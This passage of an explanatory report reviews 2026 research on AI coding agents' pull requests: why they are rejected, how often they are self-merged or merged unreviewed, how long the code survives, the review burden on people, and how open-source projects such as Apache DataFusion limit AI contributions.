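Only 35.7 percent of the unmerged pull requests were clear failures by the agent, where tests failed or a reviewer said the change did not work. Another 31.2 percent failed for workflow reasons, for example because the request was a duplicate, was only a test, or had sat untouched for too long. The researchers found no visible reason for the remaining 33.1 percent.

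These shares make it possible to estimate how often the agents' code was at fault. Peralta and colleagues drew their sample from a set of 9,799 requests, of which projects had rejected 37 percent. If only the clear failures count, the agents failed in about 13 percent of all 9,799 requests. If every unexplained rejection was also the agent's fault, the figure is 25 percent. Both estimates are well below the 37 percent failure rate that the merge rate would suggest.

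The other studies broadly agree. Alam and colleagues read 326 rejected bug fixes and attributed 39 percent of the rejections to technical problems, mostly failing tests and fixes that were wrong or incomplete. The most common single reason, at 22 percent, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged requests, 562 of which were still accessible. Of those, 228 had no meaningful engagement from a person, 142 were duplicates, and 133 had problems in the code, usually a failed build or test. That last share is lower than in the other two studies, possibly because a request with failing tests that nobody discussed could be counted as abandoned.

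Rejecting a pull request as a duplicate is weak evidence that its code is bad. If the shop's developer has three agents attempt the shipping fix and merges the version she likes best, the other two requests count as rejections even if they are correct. Developers can easily do this with agents, but few would ask three colleagues to fix the same bug.

Agents' pull requests are also rejected for different reasons. In the sample of bug fixes, tests were the problem in 50 of Codex's 91 rejections. Of Devin's 50 rejected requests, 27 expired, because many projects have a bot that closes inactive requests. Peralta and colleagues found clear failures in 48 percent of Codex's rejected requests and 24 percent of Devin's. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence against Devin than against Codex, although Devin's merge rate is far lower.

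Some of the recorded reasons for rejection are not very informative. Maintainers didn't merge one request titled "testing DO NOT MERGE", and another project turned down a request with the comment that it "doesn't look like it belongs in our repo". Four requests in Ehsani and colleagues' sample failed on legal grounds, for instance because a project requires contributors to sign a licence agreement, which an agent can't do.

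### Who does the merging

A merge is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the person who started the agent may be the only one involved. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account opened and merged 77.5 percent of the merged agent requests in AIDev's curated subset, compared with 57.6 percent of merged human requests.

Self-merged requests are normally merged by the developer who launched the agent, not by the agent itself, because Codex, Claude Code and usually Cursor work through the developer's account. Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, so if the shop's developer gives one of them a bug and then merges the request herself, it doesn't count as self-merged. By Ehsani and colleagues' counts, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together wrote 80 percent of the merged requests, so 77.5 percent is close to the highest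 value this measure could reach unless bots also merge their own requests. The figure mostly shows that developers who use these three agents nearly always merge the results themselves.

Yoshioka and colleagues also report that self-merging multiplies the odds of a merge by 219 for people and 5,419 for agents. These numbers are probably so large because of how self-merging is defined. A request counts as self-merged only if the same account opened and merged it. An unmerged request can therefore never count, so the variable partly contains the outcome it is supposed to predict.

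A developer who merges her own pull request may have read every line in her editor before opening it, and on a project with one active maintainer there is nobody else to ask. But the merge shows only that she was satisfied with what she had asked for. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes an analysis by Raida and Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, which found that usually one developer handled the request and nobody else on the project saw the code.

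### Merging without review

Many of these merges happen too fast for anyone to have read much after the request opened. Russo found that 57.7 percent of merged requests were merged within six minutes. That share was 80 percent among requests without a review or comment, while those with either took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

People also rush their own work through, though less often. In the repositories where Russo could compare the two, 9.6 percent of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes of being opened and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of people's.

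All of this describes 2025, and practice seems to have changed since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the full histories of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share was about 12 percent, slightly below the roughly 14 percent for requests written by people. The median time to merge an agent request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, compared with about eight hours for people's requests.

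Projects also skipped review more often for some kinds of changes than for others. Among projects that merged some requests without review, 69 percent of agents' test changes went unreviewed, but only 25 percent of their bug fixes did. Projects seem to have considered risk, since a bad test is usually less dangerous than a bad fix.

More review does not have to mean more independent review. This table shows who took part in the discussion of merged requests, averaged over projects and over the whole period:

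| Who reviewed the request | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share without review is well above 12 percent here because the average includes the early months and gives a tiny project as much weight as a busy one. For an agent's request, "the author" in the table is the developer who launched the agent, and how to interpret the table depends on whether she counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is considered the author, she does count, and someone other than the author reviewed 65.5 percent of the agents' requests, compared with 48 percent of people's. If the agent is considered a tool, she was checking her own work, and the share with an independent reviewer falls to 25.4 percent.

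Both readings are partly right. She didn't write the code and can notice mistakes in it as a colleague would. But she chose the task and the instructions. If she has misunderstood what the shop promised its customers, the agent will implement her misunderstanding and she will approve it, though a colleague might have caught it.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that other research suggests review is getting weaker. Yu and colleagues followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more of the agents' requests over time and commented less. This is compatible with projects reviewing more of their requests, since each reviewer can still look less closely.

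### Code that people finished

A merged request may also contain work that the agent didn't do or had to redo. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged requests. In 7.7 percent, the agent revised the code after a reviewer gave feedback, and in another 7.7 percent, a reviewer added commits. 79.1 percent showed no sign of either. The interventions mostly concerned missing tests, CI settings and the project's conventions, and rarely the main functionality.

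Reviewers had visibly intervened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but in only one of Codex's 167. Merged Copilot requests in 2025 had often been through something like a normal review, while merged Codex requests seldom had, at least in public. Copilot's low merge rate and Codex's high one are therefore not directly comparable.

Revisions are more common if one counts every change between submission and merge, whoever prompted it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found such changes in 214 of 475 merged Claude Code requests (45.1 percent). People revised a similar share of their merged requests, 41.5 percent, so revision alone does not show that an agent did badly.

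Pull requests that get more review are not always more likely to be merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor that a project would merge an agent's request. But Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8 percent lower odds of a merge for agents' requests and 2.7 percent higher odds for people's. Perhaps reviewers start with requests that look promising, and a long discussion with an agent means it keeps getting something wrong.

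### Whether merged code is correct

A project can merge code that later turns out to be wrong. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, from the same Python projects and periods. The researchers identified which changes had introduced bugs that someone later found. Agents' pull requests introduced such bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not significant.

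That result is reassuring about the code that projects accepted, but it doesn't cover the code they rejected. Agents may also get easier work. Their most common task in these projects was documentation, which is unlikely to introduce bugs. If their work is easier overall, an equal number of bugs per request would mean that they do worse on difficult changes.

Later pull requests sometimes mention the ones they fix. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined pull requests that mention an earlier agent request. When an agent also wrote the later request, more than half of the mentions were for corrections. This share isn't a failure rate, because it leaves out agent requests that were never mentioned again, including those that kept working.

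Reverts are an imperfect sign that a merge was a mistake. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* considered using them but did not, because projects also undo changes during a redesign or other maintenance. Many mistakes are also never reverted. If the shipping fix had broken the voucher rules, the shop's developer could have reverted it, but she would more likely have corrected the one wrong line, and the original request would still count as merged and never reverted.

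Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by giving every agent the same tasks, but they usually haven't measured whether anyone would want the code. SWE-bench counts a task as solved when hidden tests pass. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition, the maker of Devin, launched in October 2026, instead grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1 percent. Comparing this score with the merge rates above doesn't show that agents have got worse, because the tasks are different and the person deciding on GitHub is often the one who asked for the change.

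### How long merged code lasts

*Will It Survive?* (2026) found that developers did not modify agents' lines sooner than human ones, which they might have done if the agents' code were poor. The study covered 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests, from agents and people, had added to 215 repositories in AIDev. With every request weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. Among lines not yet modified, an agent's was 17 percent less likely to be modified at any given moment than a human's in the same repository.

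Code that lasts isn't necessarily good. When the shop begins Saturday deliveries, the human's copy of the delivery rule is changed but the agent's duplicate is forgotten, so it gives customers the wrong date. A survival study would still count the duplicate as surviving and the human's original line as replaced. Unused code is even more likely to survive, since nobody has a reason to change it.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how long agents' code survives, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) lists several. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by people last longer than lines written by any agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon people's and agents' lines disappear, but agents' lines needed more corrections. Kraishan found that projects change some agents' code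 less often than people's, and other agents' code about as often as people's.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab went back to the code in the 215 repositories to see whether the agents or the methods caused the disagreement. They ran 88 combinations of nine choices that researchers make in such studies, including whether to follow a moved line by its number or its content and whether to count renaming a variable as a modification.

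The researchers grouped Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex together, and Copilot dominated the group. For these agents, the choices changed the size of the difference but rarely its direction, and the agents' code lasted longer than people's in more of the combinations than chance would produce. For Devin, the result depended on whether the analysis treated lines of code as independent. When the analysis across repositories did so, 15 of 22 combinations showed that projects modified Devin's code sooner than people's. But lines are not independent, because a single decision to delete a folder could remove 5,000 of them. When the researchers allowed for this by treating lines from the same repository as related, only three of the 22 combinations still showed a difference, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. Within repositories, they found no difference for Devin.

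Whether agents' code needs more corrections is still unclear. The researchers repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, and the result depended on how they sorted the later commits into fixes and other changes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with people who had read the commits, while language models agreed with them about as well as the people did with each other.

People made most of the later modifications to agents' code, whichever method the researchers used.

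## What reviewing agent changes costs people

Reviewing effort is the time and attention people give a change before somebody merges or rejects it. For the shop's shipping fix, that might be ten minutes, most of them spent on code outside the diff. If the reviewer is on holiday when the request arrives, it may stay open for two weeks and still take only ten minutes of work.

### Measuring effort

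Nobody records those ten minutes. GitHub stores the times at which people open, comment on, approve and merge a request, so researchers estimate effort from these traces or ask reviewers about it. Every measure can go wrong in both directions:

| Measure | Too low when | Too high when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | A reviewer reads for an hour and finds nothing wrong | Bots write many of the comments |
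| Review rounds | One round covers twenty hard problems | Each typo needs a new approval |
| Time to merge | A reviewer drops other work to start at once | Nobody looks at the request for weeks |
| Requests per reviewer | Requests have become larger | Reviewers approve many of them unread |
| Hours that reviewers report | They forget short interruptions | The work was tedious and felt longer |

Review effort is hardest to measure when someone approves a change without commenting, because the record looks the same whether they studied every line or never opened the diff. Bot comments are easier to deal with, but only if researchers look for them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that review bots had written about half of all the comments at the company they studied, and excluded those comments from their analysis.

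### Predicting effort when a request opens

A team could plan better if it knew in advance which pull requests would take a lot of work to review. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this for 33,707 agent requests from AIDev. They counted the reviews and comments on each request and called the top fifth high-effort. Their model used only facts available at submission, such as the lines added and deleted, the number and types of files, the length of the description and whether it included a plan.

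The researchers trained the model on older requests and tested it on newer ones. Given a high-effort request and one that wasn't, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ranking by the number of changed lines alone was right 93 percent of the time. In repositories the model had not seen before, its score fell to 83 percent and the score for size alone fell to 65, so a team can't rely on another project's size limit to identify high-effort requests. A language model that read only the descriptions did hardly better than guessing.

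A team that closely reviewed only the fifth of pull requests that the model ranked highest would catch 69 percent of the high-effort ones. The model is less useful for small changes. Of the flagged pull requests with fewer than 51 lines, only 3.5 percent were high-effort.

The measure of effort is also flawed. Developers merged 28.3 percent of the requests within a minute, nearly all of them from Codex. These requests get low effort scores however difficult the code was, because there was hardly time for anyone to discuss them. The model therefore partly predicts whether people will review a request at all.

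Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) had much less success with the same dataset in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*. They tried to predict the number of review comments and the hours until a merge, which is harder than picking out the top fifth. Their models explained 20 percent of the variation in comments and 12 percent in time to merge, and their predictions of merge time were off by 24 hours on average. Measures of the diff, such as the number of lines and files, were more important for predicting effort than acceptance, for which the lengths of the title and description ranked higher.

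The weak result for time to merge makes sense, because much of that time depends on when a reviewer is free, which the diff doesn't show.

### When requests double and reviewing hours do not

Suppose one developer does all the shop's reviews and has eight hours a week for them. That is realistic, since the median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends six to ten. If a review takes her half an hour on average, she can do 16 a week.

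| Requests per week | Reviewing work | Share of her eight hours | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 hours | 38% | 1.5 working hours |
| 12 | 6 hours | 75% | 7.5 working hours |
| 24 | 12 hours | 150% | Longer every week |

The waits come from a standard formula for a single queue in which requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length:

average wait = average review time × load / (1 − load)

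Load is the share of the reviewer's reviewing hours that the work takes up. At 12 requests a week, the formula gives three times half an hour, or 90 minutes of reviewing time. Because she reviews for only a fifth of a 40-hour week, those 90 minutes are spread over about 7.5 working hours.

When requests rise from 6 to 12 a week, the reviewer's work doubles but the wait becomes five times as long, because she is more likely to be busy with other requests when a new one arrives. She still has two hours to spare each week. When requests rise from 12 to 24 a week, she can't keep up. She finishes 16 a week and the other eight join the backlog. After ten weeks, 80 requests are waiting, and a new one will take five weeks to reach her. Her effort has risen only from six hours a week to eight, so judging it by waiting time would greatly exaggerate the increase.

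To keep up with 24 requests a week, she would have to find four more hours, cut each review to 20 minutes, or approve eight requests unread. Otherwise the shop has to send her fewer requests, or ones that take less time to check.

Reviewing revisions also takes time. If a third of 12 pull requests come back for a second full review, the reviewer does 16 reviews and has no time to spare. Real teams have several reviewers and deal with urgent changes first, but they face the same choices.

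### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied mostly let people review less. It sells customer support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for coding tools without limits. The researchers obtained its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

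The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and used colleagues' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by 46 percent. Reviewers had to handle all the extra requests, whatever the cause.

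The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests. The median length of a request also rose from 35 lines to 61, which is similar to the growth DX measured across its customers.

The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Applying the paper's approximate shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where the extra requests went:

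| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only about as much as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84 percent of all requests, up from about 19 percent.

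These records can't show how much reviewing effort changed. It grew a great deal if reviewers read every request they approved without comment, but hardly at all if they only clicked the approve button.

Waiting times are misleading here too. The longest waits shortened in 2026 because more pull requests were merged without comments from a person, so the drop doesn't show that reviewers had caught up. Among all merged requests, the 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge rose in 2025, peaking at about 66 hours before it fell in 2026. Among those that received comments from a person, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, above its earlier level of 63.

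The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and about 90 percent had the label by the end of the period. He and his colleagues compared labelled requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, labelled requests took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merge or closure and received about 9 percent more comments from people, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. The developers may have used AI for different kinds of work, so this doesn't show that AI caused the delay.

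Lighter review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Reverts per developer grew more slowly than requests. After merging an AI-labelled request, developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but the increase for new features was almost as large, which suggests they were simply busier. The study had no data on outages or unfixed defects, so its results are evidence only against a sudden collapse. They also come from one company with unusually good conditions for using AI.

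### Slower reviews at hundreds of companies

Chen and Stratton (2026), two Harvard economists, used much broader data in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. They compared firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using firms that had not yet adopted them as a comparison group.

The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, they produced 30 percent more lines of code and 23 percent more pull requests. But they did not finish significantly more work, measured by issues resolved in Jira, a task management program, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, more of the changes needed revisions, and reviewers wrote more comments.

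The press has reported a 49 percent increase in review time. In *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, Cross (2026) describes this as the increase in the time from pull request to merge, and adds that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13 percent. Cross attributes these results to a November update of the paper but cites them alongside the 23 percent growth in pull requests from the August version, so the 49 percent may also come from the August version.

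Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) gives different figures for the November revision, which covers 655 firms and data up to August 2026. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 percent. Pull requests increased by 35.7 percent and resolved issues by 13.7 percent, though the economists describe the rise in issues as borderline.

According to Woodruff, requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5 percent longer. The number of requests also rose by 35.7 percent. If reviewers had worked 58.5 percent longer on each one, their total work would have more than doubled, but the economists estimate that review labour rose by 43.4 percent, while coding labour fell by 22.7 percent. Much of the longer review time was therefore probably spent waiting for the author to reply or the reviewer to look again.

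Even so, review labour rose by a considerable 43.4 percent, which suggests that the typical firm reacted differently from the one that He and colleagues studied. Comments per change rose by 38.6 percent, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without much reading, but he withdrew the claim after seeing the paper.

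The difference may come from the kinds of firms in the data. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. The company in He's study also had a public target for merged requests, which gave it a reason to keep reviews from delaying them. Late in the period, it began to approve some requests automatically.

Slow review could limit software output more as agents improve. In a simulation that Woodruff cites from the revision, output grows by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4 percent if it speeds up as quickly as coding does. These figures depend on the economists' model of how firms produce software, but with a gap this large, a company might be tempted to cut review short.

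Another working paper, published in May 2026 by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through six stages, from writing lines of code to releasing a finished product, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports that it also used internal records from Microsoft. Autocomplete tools raised the amount of code that developers submitted for review by about 40 percent, and adding conversational assistants brought the increase to 140 percent.

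The gap between code written and software released grew much wider with autonomous agents. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) reports 741 percent more lines of code but only 20 percent more releases, and concludes that review is the bottleneck.

The two numbers alone don't show that review is a bottleneck. If the shop releases a new version every Friday, it has 52 releases a year whether each contains three changes or thirty. Agents may also need more lines for the same feature, and a release can wait for testing or for a decision about what customers want. Chen and Stratton provide better evidence because they directly measured what happened to reviews.

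### What reviewers report

Surveys can cover some of what activity records miss, such as whether reviewers read as carefully as they would have liked. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 between late July and late August 2026. In part of the survey, they asked whether certain problems had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began. Only developers with experience from before then could answer, and each saw a random selection of topics, so the figures below come from 242 to 317 people per question. The remaining respondents to each question saw no change.

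| Problem | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| A poorly explained request took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
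| The request lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across requests | 24% | 32% |
| The author's changes did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The results for size and thoroughness are the clearest signs of a greater burden, but they measure how often a problem occurs, not how bad it is. For example, 35 percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

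Fifty-six percent of reviewers said they found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews than before, while 22 percent found it easier. The share who said reviewing drained them more was also 56 percent, and 53 percent said they had less patience and focus for it.

Pull request descriptions got much better, probably because agents write long and orderly ones. Yet reviewers also spend more time on poorly explained requests. This may be because a full description often isn't enough for a difficult change, and the author can no longer fill the gaps. For example, when a reviewer asks why the shop's agent wrote a second function for working days, the developer who submitted it may not have known that one already existed.

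Reviewers also used to decide how closely to read a pull request based on what they knew about its author. One interviewee said that this no longer works, and that every pull request now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". Reviewing good developers' work therefore takes more effort, even if their code is as good as before.

Several of the survey's results contradict the interviews. Interviewees complained about repeated mistakes and about authors who handled review comments badly, while survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees because they reviewed more than almost anyone else in two large repositories, so their experience is probably not typical. But only about 9 percent of the people invited to the survey gave usable answers, and they had to remember what reviewing was like before AI.

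### Who bears the cost

An agent can save its user hours and leave the reviewer with as much work as before. Without an agent, the shop's developer might have spent an afternoon finding the shipping bug, and her colleague ten minutes checking the fix. With an agent, she spends two minutes describing the problem, and he still needs ten minutes for the review. If she submits the result without reading it, he may need longer because he is the first person to look for mistakes.

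Some reviewers in Newman's interviews were irritated by this shift. One had tried without success to coach an agent through its author, and complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". When survey respondents named the two most helpful changes to working practices that they had tried or seen, the two most common choices both gave part of the work back to the author. These were expecting authors to review their own work (27 percent) and providing more context about the author's intentions (26 percent).

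Review work is also unevenly divided. He and colleagues used medians because a few people reviewed so much that they distorted the monthly averages. In the Harvard data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews, according to Woodruff. A company can hire more developers, but they need time to learn the code before they can relieve these people. If the only person who understands the shop's delivery rules has no hours left, spare time elsewhere on the team doesn't help much.

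Reviewers sometimes spend effort on requests that are then abandoned. Dao and colleagues examined 2,364 agent requests on which a person had given feedback. Projects rejected 3.8 percent of them after more than 14 days without a new commit in response. That is a small share, though they describe agents as often giving up at this stage. The figure excludes abandoned requests that nobody had closed.

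*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests written by AI. Of the respondents, 77.8 percent said that the number of requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI-generated requests from newcomers were a problem for 60.7 percent, but only 25.9 percent called them a major one. A second paper uses the same sample, so it doesn't independently confirm these results.

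Pull requests from newcomers have always taken extra effort to review, because reviewers have to explain the project's conventions as well as the problems in the code. Reviewers do this partly because the contributor should need less help next time. If the newcomer only pastes the explanation into an agent, the reviewer may have to repeat it on the next pull request. This is one reason some projects now limit what they accept.

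## How open-source projects limit what they review

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and change, and most have also let anyone open a pull request. The maintainers, who run a project and decide what to merge, are often volunteers. Developers inside companies also spend more time reviewing, but a company can tell its staff to slow down. Maintainers can't do that with strangers, so many now restrict who may send changes, how many they may send, and on what conditions.

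### Quick to create, slow to judge

The effort of writing pull requests used to keep their number down. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, recalls that contributors had to carve them "out of granite with a chisel". A coding agent can now write one from a one-sentence prompt, but an expert may still need an hour to judge it, because she has to find out whether the problem is real, whether the change fixes its cause and whether the project wants it.

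Maintainers could once infer that someone who had spent a weekend learning the code for a small fix probably cared about the project and would be around to answer questions. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, explains in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* why that inference no longer works. Recruiters look at GitHub profiles, so people who want to improve theirs can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests, without ever using the software. Neil suspects that this accounts for a substantial share of the pull requests that arrive, but calls the suspicion cynical.

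Estimates of how many pull requests are "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI output produced in bulk, vary widely. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (October 2026) reports that respondents considered 25 percent of incoming pull requests to be slop. The survey had 234 responses (Maldonado, 2026, *El 25% de los PR en el software libre son AI slop*). Large projects are the most affected, and their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

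Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted only pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. They found 1,786 in 76 of 10,000 popular repositories. Maintainers flagged at most a handful a month until mid-2025, but maintainers flagged 335 of the requests opened in July 2026. These counts are lower bounds, since other projects may mark such requests differently or not at all.

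The median flagged request changed 37 lines in two files, less than half the 90 lines of a typical agent request in AIDev's curated subset. A size limit would therefore let most flagged requests through.

### Apache DataFusion

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine, which is the part of a data system that plans and runs queries. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

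In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, a post from October, Lamb (2026) says he now gives priority to people who use the software, earlier contributors, requests that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere. He used to review newcomers' requests first, because the project needed people to write code and teaching them was an investment. But new requests took so much of his time that longtime contributors often waited weeks for him, and larger projects made less progress. Newcomers also often answered his comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI output. He saw no point in prompting an agent through somebody else when he could do it himself.

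*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 1 December 2026) describes how the project also changed its rules. Contributors without write access may have only three requests open at a time, not counting drafts, so they have to choose which changes matter most to them. Because the limit applies to each person, the total can still grow as new people arrive. Two hundred contributors with three requests each would have 600 open, more than October's 500.

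DataFusion's AI policy now asks agents to open requests only with meaningful human oversight. A script labels "prolific authors", who probably put little effort into each request. Maintainers are now quicker to close requests that seem to lack oversight, especially when the author ignores review comments or pastes in an agent's replies. Lamb had always been reluctant to close requests, but came to feel that such contributors were "effectively stealing my attention". He still thinks most of them mean well.

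Testing had become a bottleneck too. CI jobs used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The project moved these tests to contributors' forks (their own copies of the repository), where they use the contributors' GitHub capacity. Waits in the main repository fell back to minutes. This reduced the project's load from testing outside pull requests but not the amount of code to read.

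Lamb also asks for changes far more often, even on requests that another maintainer has approved, because some maintainers seem to rely only on a coding agent's review. One request began with more than 1,200 changed lines of code and tests that made its effect on the program hard to verify. After several revisions, the team merged a 191-line version that showed the change in behaviour clearly. At 200 lines an hour, this version takes about one hour to read instead of six. Lamb still had to deal with the long version first, so the shorter one mostly saves time for people who read the code later.

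Another pull request shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb asked the author to read its long code comments and say the same things in their own words. Other patches had problems that shortening couldn't fix. Several people sent patches for subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries, and each patch handled one special case but caused wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a general design.

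The number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote in December, and he doesn't expect that to change. It might have climbed faster without the new rules, but DataFusion has no comparison to show whether it would have.

### What projects require

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) collects 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. The table gives an example of each main kind of rule and the number of policies that include that kind.

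| Rule | Example | What the project requires | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | rust-analyzer, a code analysis tool | A person involved in the change must understand what the AI produced | 189 |
| Disclosure | Deno, a program for running JavaScript | Contributors must mention AI use in the description | 137 |
| No AI-written code | Zig, a programming language | No AI output in code or prose | 42 |
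| No autonomous agents | llama.cpp, software for running language models | Agents without human oversight must not contribute | 26 |
| A cap on requests | Kilo Code, a coding agent | No more than three open at a time | 3 |
| No outside requests | PocketBase, a server for small applications | Only existing collaborators may open them | 3 |

Projects ban AI-written code much less often than they permit it with conditions. Of the 281 policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage it. The same researchers found 78 percent in an earlier, smaller sample, so there is no sign of a general move towards bans. One project, NetBox, replaced its ban with guidance for agents. But Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source projects, banned AI-generated contributions in its terms of service, according to Raskin and colleagues.

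The researchers found a written AI policy in 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories they searched, or about 12 percent. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers have already revised about half. In the Linux Foundation's survey, by contrast, 35 percent of projects had a formal policy permitting AI contributions (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). That share may be higher because maintainers who had thought about the subject were more likely to answer.

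Projects have conflicting rules for disclosing AI use. Apache Kafka accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message, RustPython forbids that line and asks for "Assisted-by" instead, and Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to remove AI co-authors. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model, to avoid advertising the company that sells it. A study that identifies Claude Code's work by its co-author line will miss it in projects that forbid the line.

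Maintainers of the testing tool Vitest label a pull request "maybe automated" if they suspect an autonomous agent submitted it. The request closes after three days unless a person responds.

A project can rely on people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers, instead of judging each request from a stranger. Lamb, for example, gives priority to a request that another contributor has approved. A project can also denounce people. The Ghostty terminal project keeps a public list of people who have made bad AI contributions. Anyone on the list can no longer contribute, and other projects may use it too.

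Some projects have stopped accepting outside code altogether. PocketBase says this is temporary and asks people to link to their fork in an issue or discussion. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue refuse outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 pull requests waiting in late June. Its maintainers now use agents to help work through the backlog.

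### GitHub's settings

Projects once had to enforce limits on pull requests by hand or with their own scripts. In February 2026, GitHub let maintainers restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off completely, which also hides existing ones. In June 2026, it added a cap on how many pull requests each person without write access can have open. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by name, a simple form of vouching. Drafts don't count toward the cap, so an agent can still open any number of them, though reviewers can ignore drafts more easily. Later that month, GitHub also let projects restrict issue creation to collaborators.

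The most recent addition, from 28 October, lets maintainers exempt people from the cap if their accounts are old enough or if the project has merged enough of their earlier pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated.

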